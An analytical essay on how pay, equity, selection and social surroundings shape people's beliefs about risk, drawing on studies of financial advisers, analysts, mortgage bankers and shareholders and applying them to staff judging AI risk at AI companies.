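The order in which people learn things can help separate self-deception from ordinary dishonesty. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy and colleagues asked people to recommend one of two investments to a client, and offered them a commission for recommending a particular one. Some advisers learned about the commission before they compared the investments, and others only after they had compared them and formed an opinion.

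The commission distorted advice more when advisers knew about it from the start, even though both groups knew the same facts and stood to earn the same commission by the time they gave their advice. Willingness to mislead clients for money would not alone explain the difference, because advisers in either group could have done that. The likely reason is that advisers who knew about the commission from the start could interpret the information in its favour as they read it. Those who learned of it after deciding that the other investment was better would have had to argue themselves out of that conclusion.

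This is some of the clearest evidence that a financial incentive can affect how people reason as well as what they say. It is also a reason to consider when a person acquired a stake. An AI researcher who studied the risks for years before anyone offered her shares formed her early views without that incentive, unlike one who first thought about the risks after joining a company. This would give her only limited protection from bias, though, because both researchers will interpret new evidence while holding shares.

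### Advisers who follow their own advice

A cynical financial adviser would put his clients into funds that pay him well and put his own savings somewhere better. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, looked for this pattern in the records of two Canadian firms. The records covered more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients between 1999 and 2013, and included the personal investments of most of the advisers.

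Advisers favoured expensive, actively managed funds, in which a manager picks the investments, over cheaper funds that track the market. They did so with their own money as well as their clients'. The funds in advisers' own portfolios charged an average of 2.44% a year, compared with 2.35% for their clients' funds. After fees, both groups did about three percentage points a year worse than a passive benchmark with similar risk.

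Real estate agents appear to be less sincere. They leave their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sell them at higher prices, according to a study by Levitt and Syverson cited in Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero's 2018 draft.

An adviser might still buy bad funds so that he could tell clients he owned them too. To test this, the draft examines more than 400 advisers who stopped advising. With no clients left to persuade, they still bought expensive, actively managed funds that had recently done well, and they traded more often than before. Across the whole sample, advisers would have earned about 0.75 percentage points a year more by copying their own clients' portfolios.

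So the advisers were largely sincere, and their beliefs suited their interests, but the same data suggest that commissions did not cause those beliefs. The records include some advisers' own investments from when they were ordinary clients, before they began advising. They were already buying investments that had recently done well, and if anything did so slightly less once they were advising. Their other investing habits hardly changed either, and a few years of earning commissions did not noticeably shift them towards funds that paid commissions.

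Selection explains this better. Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest that people may become advisers partly because they already believe that skilled managers beat the market. They add that a firm could profit by hiring people who sincerely believe in the expensive advice they give, though they doubt that this happened at the two firms they studied, where advisers ran their own businesses under the firm's brand. One-sided information could also have played a part, since many of the future advisers had been clients and may have picked up their views from their own advisers.

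The clients lost money either way. Clients whose advisers ranked in the worst tenth for returns on their own investments earned about 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients whose advisers ranked in the best tenth. Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that banning commissions would help less than regulators hope, because advisers who believe in expensive funds would keep recommending them. That is right about existing advisers, but over a longer period a ban might change who chooses to do the job.

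Some advisers may not be sincere. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier version of the work, reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests, and the 2018 draft allows that conflicts of interest may be decisive for some advisers. The researchers also disclosed that five financial institutions supplied data along with C$55,000 of research support to the university where Previtero then worked. This is a conflict of interest, since the conclusion that advisers are mistaken but sincere suits the industry fairly well. It is a reason to discount the conclusion, but only slightly, because the conclusion comes from trading records.

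### Analysts who tell two audiences different things

The best evidence of strategic misreporting comes from stock analysts. An analyst at a bank publishes forecasts of a company's profits and recommends that investors buy, hold or sell its shares. If the bank also earns fees from the company, or hopes to, the analyst has a reason to make the forecasts and recommendations more favorable.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, saw that comparing analysts' recommendations with their forecasts could separate sincere optimists from strategic ones. Small investors tend to follow the recommendations, while professional investors pay more attention to the forecasts. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too optimistic in both. One who is trying to win over small investors without misleading the professionals will issue a glowing recommendation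 and a restrained forecast.

They found a lot of the second pattern, and more of it where analysts' incentives conflicted with investors' interests. According to a summary from the CFA Institute (2014), a professional body for investment managers, analysts with ties to a company made more positive recommendations than other analysts and were slower to downgrade them, yet they issued at least as many negative profit forecasts. Pressure from investment banking and the analyst's own past behaviour strongly predicted the distortion, but being a star analyst did not.

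A cautious forecast isn't necessarily the analyst's honest opinion, because company managers like forecasts they can beat. Perhaps neither statement reveals what the analyst thinks. But sincere optimism can't explain why the same analyst is cheerful in one and cautious in the other.

Li and Xing (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, found that analysts who behaved this way made less accurate forecasts, but that it helped them keep their jobs or avoid demotion. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, describe earlier research in which analysts privately gave useful information to a small circle of fund managers while being too optimistic with the public.

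The analysts had two audiences and could give each a different message. The Canadian advisers had their own money at stake, and most of them invested it as though they believed what they told their clients. It is therefore worth comparing what people at AI companies tell the public about risk with what they tell investors, regulators and one another, and with what they do with their own shares.

### How far judging AI risk resembles auditing

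These results don't support a simple rule that more money produces more bias. The effect of an employer was fairly small among the professional auditors and much larger among the E-Settle agents, but the two experiments differed in so many ways that it is hard to say why. Age and experience made no difference to the auditors' answers, and neither did whether they worked out the right accounting before or after judging the company's version. The lack of an order effect is a little surprising, given how much order mattered in *Bribing the Self*. Perhaps order made no difference because the auditors already knew who they were working for in both cases.

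The evidence also varies in quality. The main E-Settle result held up with a second set of participants, and Sah and Loewenstein found similar effects in paediatrics and family medicine. But the original researchers ran both checks, and independent teams have often failed to reproduce other experiments in which a brief reminder changes people's attitudes. The records of thousands of Canadian advisers are stronger evidence than a five-minute survey.

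Someone at an AI company who reviews the safety of a new model is in some ways like an auditor. Her employer has already concluded that the model is ready for release, and her job is to accept or reject that conclusion. Rejecting it would disappoint colleagues who sit near her, while a mistake would mostly hurt strangers. Moore and colleagues describe auditors in much the same position, and argue that such immediate pressures influence judgement more than distant penalties do.

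A safety reviewer at an AI company is in several respects in a worse position than an auditor. SEC rules generally forbid auditors to own shares in the companies they audit, whereas a safety reviewer may have most of her wealth in her employer's equity. Auditors have accounting standards to apply, even if the standards don't cover every case. They can also learn from past failures, because companies with false accounts do eventually collapse, while there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Even regular feedback may not correct a bias, since the Canadian financial advisers saw poor returns in their own accounts for years and kept buying the same kind of fund.

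Auditors who approve bad accounts seldom lose their savings when the company fails, but a catastrophe caused by AI could kill a reviewer at an AI company and her family. That gives her a strong reason to judge the risk correctly. It may still have little influence on her judgement if the danger seems remote and her own decision seems unlikely to affect the outcome.

Taking away AI company employees' shares may not remove their bias. The E-Settle agents on a flat fee had nothing to gain from a high or low price, yet a few minutes of working for one side was enough to bias them. A safety reviewer on a fixed salary who likes her colleagues and wants the company to do well could be biased in the same way.

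## Do shareholders and workers come to believe what their holdings and jobs favour?

The E-Settle agents represented their side only briefly, for a few dollars. A person can keep a job or a block of shares for decades, long enough to stop worrying about something that once troubled her. Economists have explained why a sensible person might do this and when the harm to her would outweigh the benefit. It is harder to show that it happens, because people choose jobs and investments partly based on what they already believe.

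### Workers who decide the job is safe

In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens published a model of workers in dangerous industries. As FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996) describes it, the workers accept hazardous jobs because the wages are higher, and their beliefs about the danger adjust afterwards. The model drew on cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort people can feel after choosing one thing and giving up another. Believing that the job is safe lets a worker avoid the uncomfortable thought that he is risking his life for a wage.

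A simplified example with invented numbers shows when this belief benefits a worker. Suppose he takes a job at a mine that opens in a year, where his true probability of having an accident is 10%. Until the mine opens he worries, and the worry is as bad for him as losing $1,000 times the probability he believes in. On opening day he can buy equipment for $50 that is certain to prevent the accident.

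If an accident would cost him $1,000, a worker with accurate beliefs suffers $100 of worry and then buys the equipment for $50, for a total of $150. A worker who has convinced himself that the mine is safe doesn't worry or buy the equipment. His average loss from accidents is 10% of $1,000, or $100, so denial costs him less. If an accident would cost $2,000, accurate beliefs still cost $150, but denial costs $200. The two cost the same when an accident would cost $1,500.

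The worker would do even better with a belief somewhere in between. If an accident costs $2,000, he only needs to believe the risk is just over 2.5% to buy the equipment, and the equipment and his worry then add up to about $75. So by the same reasoning, people could underrate a danger and still take cheap precautions against it.

The example also assumes that worry doesn't grow with the size of the loss. If doubling the loss also doubled the worry, accuracy would cost $250 and denial would again cost less, at $200. So people won't necessarily face up to a danger just because it is big.

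The effect of the worker's own belief on what happens to him matters more. Suppose an accident would cost him $2,000, but only the mine's owners can install the protection, and a complaint from him would add one in ten thousand to the chance that they do. Installation would save him $200 on average, so being right about the danger is worth about two cents to him. The worry that comes with being right is still as bad for him as losing $100. In this case he loses almost nothing by denying the danger, even though it is just as great and he is just as exposed to it.

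Akerlof (1989), in *The Economics of Illusion*, applied this reasoning to voters. Each voter has almost no effect on an election, and so has almost no incentive to weigh the evidence without bias. In one example, the public fails to tax an activity that uses up a shared resource, although everyone would gain from the tax.

In the Akerlof–Dickens model, a worker knows the true risk, calculates that he would be happier not knowing it, and then no longer knows it. Econlib describes such people as fully rational agents who deliberately choose to be irrational. Few people could do that on purpose, but they can avoid reading an accident report, or read it looking for reasons why the victim was careless, and later models work in this way.

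### How denial spreads through an organisation

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) presents a model in which people working on a joint project all receive the same good or bad news about it. Each can accept bad news or find a way to discount or forget it. People in the model enjoy looking forward to success and dread failure, which gives them a reason to forget bad news. When they do, they keep working on a project they should have dropped.

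Self-deception has a limit in this model, because people may know that they are prone to it. Suppose someone remembers the news as good. If *q* is the chance of good news and λ is the share of bad news that he faces honestly, then the probability that the news really was good is

*q* ÷ [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − λ)].

If the chance of good news, *q*, is 80%, someone who never buries bad news can be certain that the good news he remembers was real. Someone who buries half of the bad news should be 89% confident, and someone who buries all of it should be only 80% confident, as he would have been without any news. People who don't realise that they bury bad news don't lower their confidence in this way, so they can deceive themselves more thoroughly.

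Bénabou's main result is about how colleagues affect each other's beliefs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten partners have developed a product and a test suggests it is dangerous. If the test is wrong and everyone carries on, each partner gains 100. If the test is right, each partner loses 10 for every one of the ten who carries on.

A partner who suspects that the test is right has more to lose by facing the truth if his nine colleagues deny it. If they accept the result and stop, he can stop too and end up with nothing, so he gives up only a hoped-for gain of 100. If they carry on, he will lose 90 even if he stops, so he must give up that hope and also expect to lose 90. Their denial nearly doubles his reason to join them, and if he does, he makes matters worse for everyone else. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

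Denial is less likely to spread when it benefits other people. Suppose the product turns out to be harmless but disappointing. Each partner who carries on earns 2 for every partner, including himself, but 2 is too little to justify his effort. If nine carry on, the tenth will still receive 18 even if he accepts the bad news. Their optimism makes the truth easier to bear, so he has less need to deny it. A sports team with poor prospects might benefit from this kind of optimism.

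When denial is harmful enough, two organisations with the same people and evidence can settle into opposite habits. In one, everyone faces bad news because everyone else does, and in the other nobody does. Leaders have the most influence over which habit prevails. A worker may lose his job if his manager ignores a warning, but a manager loses little if one worker is too hopeful, so the manager's beliefs affect the worker's much more than the other way round.

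Denial is also more likely when people can't easily leave, for instance because their pensions, professional reputations and specialised skills are tied to the organisation. Bénabou expects the problem to be worst in ventures with new and complex technologies that usually make money but carry a small chance of disaster. Worse news can force people to give up their denial, but it can also deepen that denial when their outcomes depend heavily on one another, because their colleagues' mistakes now threaten them with larger losses.

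Members of such a group may all want to silence a colleague who brings bad news, even though they would have been better off agreeing beforehand to protect her. Part of the reason is that members can never fully trust good news if they know the group buries bad news. Bénabou uses this to explain why organisations adopt whistleblower protections that they later find irritating.

The model shows that hope alone could make denial contagious, since it deliberately leaves out private information and imitation. But real organisations have both, and Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated belief at the level of a firm or market. His evidence at that level came from case studies, including the NASA shuttle disasters and Enron. He also cited a 2005 model by Van den Steen in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it. That selection would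 fill a company with optimists without anyone deceiving themselves.

### Bankers who bought houses before the crash

House prices in twenty large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Banks had encouraged the boom through securitisation, bundling home loans together and selling investors claims on the payments. After the crash, many people suspected that the bankers had known it was coming.

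Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, used public records to trace the personal home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation, drawn from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference in Las Vegas. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. A manager who foresaw the crash should have sold, or at least avoided buying more.

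The table shows transactions per 100 homeowners in each group. "Sold" means selling a home without replacing it within six months, and "bought" means buying an additional home or moving to a more expensive one.

| | Sold: managers | Sold: analysts | Sold: lawyers | Bought: managers | Bought: analysts | Bought: lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
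| 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers sold no faster than the others overall, and in 2005 they bought much faster than the analysts. After adjusting for age and for already owning several homes, Cheng and colleagues found a gap of 6.8 purchases per 100 homeowners between managers and analysts. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap with the lawyers was smaller and could have been due to chance. Between 2000 and 2010, both managers and analysts did worse with their property deals than if they had kept their original homes, and the managers' shortfall was about 2.7 percentage points larger.

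Bonuses might explain some of the buying. The managers' average income when they bought a home rose by 37% between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, against 16% for the analysts. But managers who expected the mortgage business to collapse would also have expected to lose their bonuses, so they should have spent cautiously on homes relative to their income. Cheng and colleagues found little sign of such caution, though their income figures were rough. Between 2007 and 2009, the managers also sold an unusual number of the homes they had bought during the boom, so they had probably expected the good years to last.

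This is strong evidence against the idea that most of these managers privately expected a crash. They may still have had private doubts about subprime loans, which are mortgages for riskier borrowers, since they were not buying their own homes with such loans. Some could also have bet against housing in ways that property records don't show, although such bets were hard to make.

The study cannot separate changed belief from selection. People who were optimistic about property may have been more likely to go into mortgage finance in the first place. Selection may not be the whole explanation, because in 2000 all three groups bought additional or more expensive homes at nearly the same rate, about 5.5 per 100 homeowners, so the managers did not simply have a lasting taste for property. But optimists might have waited to buy until prices began to climb. Cheng and colleagues say that their tests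 cannot identify why the managers missed the bubble, and that even someone who weighed all the available evidence correctly might have missed it.

Managers who sold mortgage securities did about six percentage points worse on their property deals than those who bought them, measured in the same way. Motivated belief would produce this gap, because the sellers had more to gain from believing that the loans were sound, but they may also have had different colleagues and information. An earlier draft, *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012), found that property lawyers did better with their own homes than the securitisation managers, so some people who worked close to the housing market avoided the managers' mistakes.

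According to Bénabou, work by Foote and colleagues found that analysts at the firms issuing mortgage securities understood fairly well how these assets would perform if house prices fell. But they gave a fall very little probability, even after prices had started to drop nationally. Wishful thinking about that probability may help explain the error, because an analyst who starts with too low an estimate can make every later calculation correctly and still reach a comforting answer.

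### Employees who keep their employer's shares

When the energy trader Enron collapsed in 2001, its employees' pension portfolios were on average 58% Enron stock. Bénabou reports that employees could have moved their money at nearly any point, but most never did. At the investment bank Bear Stearns, employees held 30% of the company's stock until its last day. Their case is more striking because they worked in finance and presumably knew how to spread their risks.

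Someone who knew that his company was about to fail would be unlikely to leave his pension in it, so these holdings are evidence against the idea that most of the staff were lying about its prospects. The holdings are weaker evidence of what the staff did believe. Many people never look at how their pension is invested, and companies often contribute their own shares to pension plans and restrict when staff can sell them. A banker might also have kept his shares because selling them would look disloyal. Cheng and colleagues preferred to study homes because loyalty can affect what people do with their employer's stock.

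Even if all these employees had been sincerely optimistic, we could not tell from the figures whether holding shares had made them so or whether they had joined the company and kept its shares because they were already optimistic. A better test would compare employees whose holdings differed for reasons unrelated to their opinions, such as a change in the rules that gave one year's recruits twice as many shares as the next year's. If the two groups had held similar views on arrival but the first became more optimistic than the second, selection could not easily explain the difference.

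### Oil workers and climate change

Oil and gas workers have an interest in the view that climate change is not very serious, since policies to reduce emissions threaten their jobs. A survey showing that they worry less about it than other people would not be enough to establish that pay shapes belief, because even a very large gap could arise solely from less worried people being more likely to choose these jobs.

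Suppose that half of 1,000 geology graduates are worried about climate change. Oil companies recruit 20% of the worried graduates and 60% of the others, so they hire 100 worried people and 300 unworried ones. A survey the next morning would find that 25% of the new oil workers were worried, compared with 67% of their former classmates, although nobody had changed their mind. (These numbers are invented, and real graduates may care less about such things when they need a job.)

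Oil workers often live in places where their neighbours, newspapers and politicians also depend on oil, so comparing them with the country as a whole mixes the effect of the job with the effect of the town. Comparing them with teachers and nurses in the same town would remove some of the town's effect, but it could also hide part of the effect the survey was meant to detect, because those teachers and nurses depend on oil money too.

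To separate the explanations, researchers would need to question the same people before they entered the industry and again some years later. A collapse in the oil price would offer another test, because people lose their jobs regardless of their views on the climate. If laid-off workers who found jobs in other industries grew more worried than similar colleagues who stayed in oil, it would suggest that working in oil had kept them less worried. It would not show whether their pay or the people they worked with had this effect.

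### Giving people a stake at random

Researchers can avoid the problem of selection by deciding who gets the stake. Bénabou describes an experiment by Mayraz, who assigned people to be buyers or sellers at some future price and paid them for predicting that price accurately. Their predictions still varied with whether they stood to gain from a high price or a low one. As in the E-Settle experiment, people could lose money if their interests biased their predictions. But nobody in Mayraz's experiment had a client to argue for, so loyalty to a client cannot explain the result.

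Ownership can also make people more pessimistic. *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs* (Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas, 2021) compared how people learn about goods they own and goods they don't. According to Chicago Booth's *People Overreact to News about Stocks (and Other Things) They Own*, participants in the main experiment received an asset resembling an imaginary stock and then saw information about its quality. They were more optimistic after good news, and more pessimistic after bad news, about an asset they owned than about one they did not. When they had no stake, they changed their beliefs by roughly as much as the rules of probability require.

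The pessimism is evidence against the view that shareholders simply ignore bad news. It also affected what people thought their possessions were worth. Owners usually want more for an object than other people would pay, but an earlier draft, *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs* (Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas, 2019), reported that this gap disappeared after bad news.

Hartzmark and colleagues' experiments can separate the effect of ownership from selection because they test what owning a good does while holding the news about it constant. The changes in belief they found seem to come more from close attention than from wishful thinking. The related *Ownership Alters Learning and Beliefs About Product Attributes* (Hirshman, Sussman and colleagues, 2019) examined memory errors and also proposed an explanation based on attention. It found that ownership strengthened the effects of motivated reasoning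 when the news was good and weakened them when the news was bad.

These participants had clear information about the quality of what they owned. Outside the laboratory, owners often have to decide whether news is bad, and a report that a company's product harms strangers may not obviously affect its share price. An owner could react strongly to a fall in profits and still find reasons to dismiss such a report.

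Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, tested whether owning shares could change people's political opinions. Before the Israeli election of March 2015, they recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters and randomly assigned 1,036 of them to receive financial assets worth $50 or $100. The assets were either linked to Israeli or Palestinian companies and share indices, or were vouchers for buying such investments. Participants could trade for up to seven weeks. The researchers asked about politics in separate surveys so that participants would not connect the questions with the trading.

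Peace overtures tend to raise both Israeli and Palestinian share prices, so the new investors had a small financial interest in negotiations. Among them, the left-wing parties, which favoured restarting peace talks, gained four to six percentage points from a base of 25%, and the right-wing parties lost four or five from a base of 36%. The fall in the right-wing vote could more easily have been chance, but chance alone would produce an overall shift from right to left this large only about 1% of the time.

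Because people were assigned at random, the opinions that those who like shares already held cannot explain the difference. Some people who were offered assets did not take part, which could have reintroduced selection bias, but Jha and Shayo's main comparison includes everyone who received an offer. They also observed how more than 97% of each group voted.

The investors' financial interest in their portfolios does not fully explain their votes. Jha and Shayo made some of them sell in the week before the election, and the effect on these people was at least as strong as on those who kept their assets. Assets worth $50 had almost as much effect as assets worth $100. The investors also did not become noticeably more supportive of cutting the tax on stock market gains, a policy that self-interested shareholders might be expected to favour.

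What they read and thought about seems to have changed. Compared with the control group, they followed more financial news, knew more about how the stock market had performed, and expected a peace agreement to do more for Israel's economy. Jha and Shayo estimate, in an analysis they describe as exploratory, that this expectation and a greater emphasis on economic issues together account for about 30% of the increase in support for peace initiatives.

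The effect on voting intentions persisted a year later. People had acquired a financial interest, learned about the world from the perspective it gave them, and kept the opinions they formed, even though some had sold their shares before they voted. Jha and Shayo caution that larger holdings could create a direct incentive, which the holdings in their study did not. Someone with most of her savings in one company would have both that incentive and the new perspective, and selling her shares would remove only the incentive.

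## How could pay and equity shape belief inside an AI company?

Jha and Shayo gave people shares at random, but nobody acquires a stake in an AI company that way. People decide whether to apply, the company chooses among them, and some of those who join soon leave. Pay can influence each of these steps, and so change what the staff believe as a group before it affects how anyone reasons.

In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kovarik (2025) imagines a company that must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. If the company cared only about money, it would gamble, because shareholders would lose no more money if the world ended than if the company went bankrupt. Kovarik argues that a company could take this gamble even if virtually every employee would rather lose the market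 share, and without anyone plotting it. He aims to show only that this is possible, and does not claim to know which mechanisms matter most in real companies. A long reply by leogao is more informative about those mechanisms, because leogao works at OpenAI.

### Who applies and who gets the job

In an invented example, an AI company has 1,000 qualified candidates, and 300 of them think its work is harmful. If 5% of those 300 and 50% of the other 700 accept offers, the company hires 15 people who think its work is harmful and 350 who don't. About 4% of the new staff think the work is harmful, compared with 30% of the candidates, though nobody has changed their mind. If the company hired at random instead, it would have to change the minds of about six in seven of the critics it hired to reach the same 4%.

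Selection can also turn honest errors into a bias. Suppose the true risk of a disaster is 10%, and people's estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 20%, so they are right on average. If only people with estimates below 5% are willing to join, the average estimate inside the company will be 2.5%, even if the staff have thought about the question as carefully as anyone else.

Higher pay could weaken this selection. If better offers persuaded 20% of the 300 critics to join instead of 5%, critics would make up about 15% of the new staff. But these recruits would have accepted the job for the pay despite their doubts, like the workers in Akerlof and Dickens's model of dangerous jobs, and would have the most to gain from losing those doubts.

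Leogao calls selective hiring "very real" and reports that lots of people who worry about human extinction refuse to join OpenAI. Anthropic's reputation for caring about safety probably attracts some of them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic to help decide the character and values of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

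Carlsmith would count as worried in a survey about the dangers of AI. He also believes, with less confidence than he would like, that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. People who don't believe this are likely to avoid working there, so Anthropic could employ many people who fear AI but very few who think the company should not exist.

Anthropic also tries to select people for their motives. Every candidate has a "culture interview", and one applicant told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that they were asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script, and other applicants remember a milder question about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue. Two former employees said the stock question was not previously part of the interview, although posts on Blind,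 an anonymous workplace site, suggest interviewers were asking it in 2025.

*AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) reports, based on a single unnamed source, that Dario Amodei has expressed concern about new staff joining for the money rather than the mission. The report drew much mockery, and The Next Web cites the engineer Gergely Orosz, who noted that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI company. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) gives Anthropic's advertised base salaries for one grade of software engineer as $320,000 to $405,000, before equity.

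The interview question is a weak test of motives because candidates can easily give the right answer without meaning it. Some spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, and a coach could easily prepare them for it. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had admitted they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. If Anthropic rejects people for such answers, it will lose some who care mainly about money, but also some who are merely candid and would be useful to a company that wants to hear about its own mistakes.

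### Who stays

At OpenAI, according to leogao, people who care a lot about extinction risk often become very stressed and leave. He thinks most felt sidelined or unhappy and few were fired. Such departures barely change the mix of views at a company that hired few critics. In the invented company, if 5 of the 15 critics and 35 of the other 350 staff left within a year, the critics' share of the staff would fall only from 4% to 3%.

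Departures matter more when a company changes direction and many of its existing staff object. Suppose half the staff come to think the work is harmful, and a third of these critics leave each year, compared with a tenth of their colleagues. After three years, critics would make up only 29% of those remaining, even if nobody had changed their mind. Unvested equity would slow this by persuading some critics to stay, but they might keep quiet to protect it.

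Long-serving staff may not be staying for the money. Leogao guesses that very able people who care mainly about money quit after a few years, either to retire or to start a company. He thinks many of the senior people who remain want to achieve something great in their field, enjoy writing code, or like being part of something important. These motives could also bias someone's view of risk. A researcher who sees her job at the company as her life's work has a reason to hope that the work isn't dangerous, even if she no longer cares what her equity is worth.

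Researchers' moves between AI companies are mixed evidence of how much money matters to them. Fortune (2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said that departures from Thinking Machines, a younger AI company, had "more to do with money than otherwise". But top researchers told Axios that they also care about access to computing power and influence over what gets built. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that many of his employees were turning down Meta's enormous offers (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*). Those who refused were evidently not seeking the largest immediate payment. But their loyalty is hard to separate from good financial judgement, because Anthropic's equity has risen so much that some of them may have earned more by staying.

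### Whom staff talk to

Carlsmith worried that Anthropic might be an echo chamber, because people tend to absorb the views of those around them. He planned to keep talking to people with varied views on AI. But he would not promise to resist every argument that moved him closer to his new colleagues' views, since some might be right.

In a discussion of Carlsmith's decision, an Anthropic employee who holds equity argued that people's social and professional surroundings distort their judgement far more than equity does. The employee thought that even choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco has at least ten times the effect of equity, though there is no data behind that figure. The E-Settle agents who were paid a flat fee were still biased, which supports the general point. Pay would still matter indirectly, because it is often the reason someone moved to San Francisco and took the job.

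The same employee could not recall ever thinking about the value of their shares while arguing internally for something that would cost Anthropic money. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The E-Settle agents noticed little of their own bias, which supports that reply.

Staff may also influence people who have never worked at the company. Carlsmith lists groupthink and a reluctance to speak out against Anthropic among the possible downsides of the company employing so many AI safety specialists. A researcher at a small charity who has close friends at Anthropic and hopes to work there might soften her criticism of the company, even though it has never paid her.

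Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed his own terms for speaking in public. He needs the company's approval for writing that is specifically about his work there, but can otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He acknowledged that informal pressure could still restrict what he says, and that he might be too busy to write. If other staff have similar experiences, the public will hear less from the people who know most about the technology, even if the company silences no one.

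Employees of a large company may think less alike than this suggests. Leogao says that OpenAI has roughly doubled in size each year he has worked there, and that recruits from Google or Amazon tend to cluster together and keep their old employer's culture. A new employee may be influenced mainly by a dozen people on her own team.

### Questions that nobody pursues

Kovarik suggests a company could keep its staff from recognising a danger by dividing up the information. If seeing the danger requires three facts, and three teams that rarely talk each know a different one, nobody will see it. Leogao doubts this explains much at OpenAI, at least so far. He says teams in big companies fail to talk to each other by default, but he doesn't think sharing more information would worry many people who aren't already worried.

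He gives more weight to what the company rewards. Staff get promotions and resources for work that is obviously useful to it. A project on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, gets a huge boost if it also makes the models more capable or prevents an embarrassing failure in an existing product. He thinks this is probably why so much work described as alignment deals with current models rather than the far more powerful systems that could follow.

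A company's commercial interest could also shape what its researchers believe by determining what they work on. Suppose a researcher spends three years fixing failures in her company's chatbot and succeeds with most of them. She might reasonably conclude from this experience that safety is going well. But the experiments that would have worried her were never run, because nobody could explain how they would help the product. She would have reasoned honestly from the evidence she had, and her shares in the company might have played no part.

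Some staff may have no settled belief for pay or equity to distort. Leogao guesses that the vast majority of people at OpenAI do not treat extinction as a serious possibility, and that perhaps most do not think seriously about human-level AI at all. Another commenter found this astonishing and asked whether there was a taboo on discussing such disagreements. Leogao replied that no taboo was necessary, because most people see their work as just a job and care more about their families and whether their colleagues are pleasant. As a comparison, he doubted that the average Amazon employee has strong opinions about the future of delivery drones.

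### "Someone worse would build it"

According to leogao, people at OpenAI justify their work by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't, and that another company would carry on if OpenAI stopped. The claim about individuals is weaker than it sounds. Kovarik points out that replacing an employee causes delays, and that the replacement is probably less skilled, since otherwise the company would have hired that person already. OpenAI would also have little reason to grant so much stock to people it could easily replace.

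The claim about companies is harder to dismiss, and Carlsmith accepts a version of it. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, currently justify the risk of building it. He thinks the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. He adds that it is very easy to make bad versions of this argument, for example when the speaker also wants to be involved.

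Another reply to Kovarik raises the worry that people at many AI companies each believe their own company would use its power better than whoever replaced it. They can't all be right. Suppose there are three companies, and if one closed, the other two would take over its business. Closing the least responsible one would then be an improvement, but its staff might believe as sincerely as staff at the other two that closing their own company would make matters worse.

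Wishful thinking is easy here because nobody can observe what the world would be like without a given company. Carlsmith imagined the AI industry without Anthropic and felt worse about it than about the real one. He warned that such comparisons can mislead unless they include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, has looked for principles that would help people tell whether racing to build a dangerous technology first is the best course or "hubristic self-delusion". As a simple precaution, staff could write down, before their shares become valuable, what would convince them that their company should stop. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

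Readers disagreed about whether Carlsmith had fooled himself. One thought his post read like a full justification for refusing the job, and accused him of straining to reach the opposite conclusion. Another, who claimed no personal stake, replied that he simply weighed the arguments differently. The post can't settle the matter, because either an honest or a self-deceived person could have written it. But readers can compare it, and the many views on AI he published before joining, with what he writes after some years at Anthropic. If he is less worried by then, the reason might be his colleagues or new evidence rather than his pay.

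### Should the people who judge danger hold equity?

The staff who help decide whether a new model is safe enough to build or release generally receive much of their pay in equity. Critics have proposed paying them in cash instead.

The cost of paying risk evaluators in cash instead of equity would be manageable. One participant in the debate estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at large AI companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash would cost about $600 million a year for 1,000 people, but only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk. For 50 evaluators, it would cost about $30 million a year.

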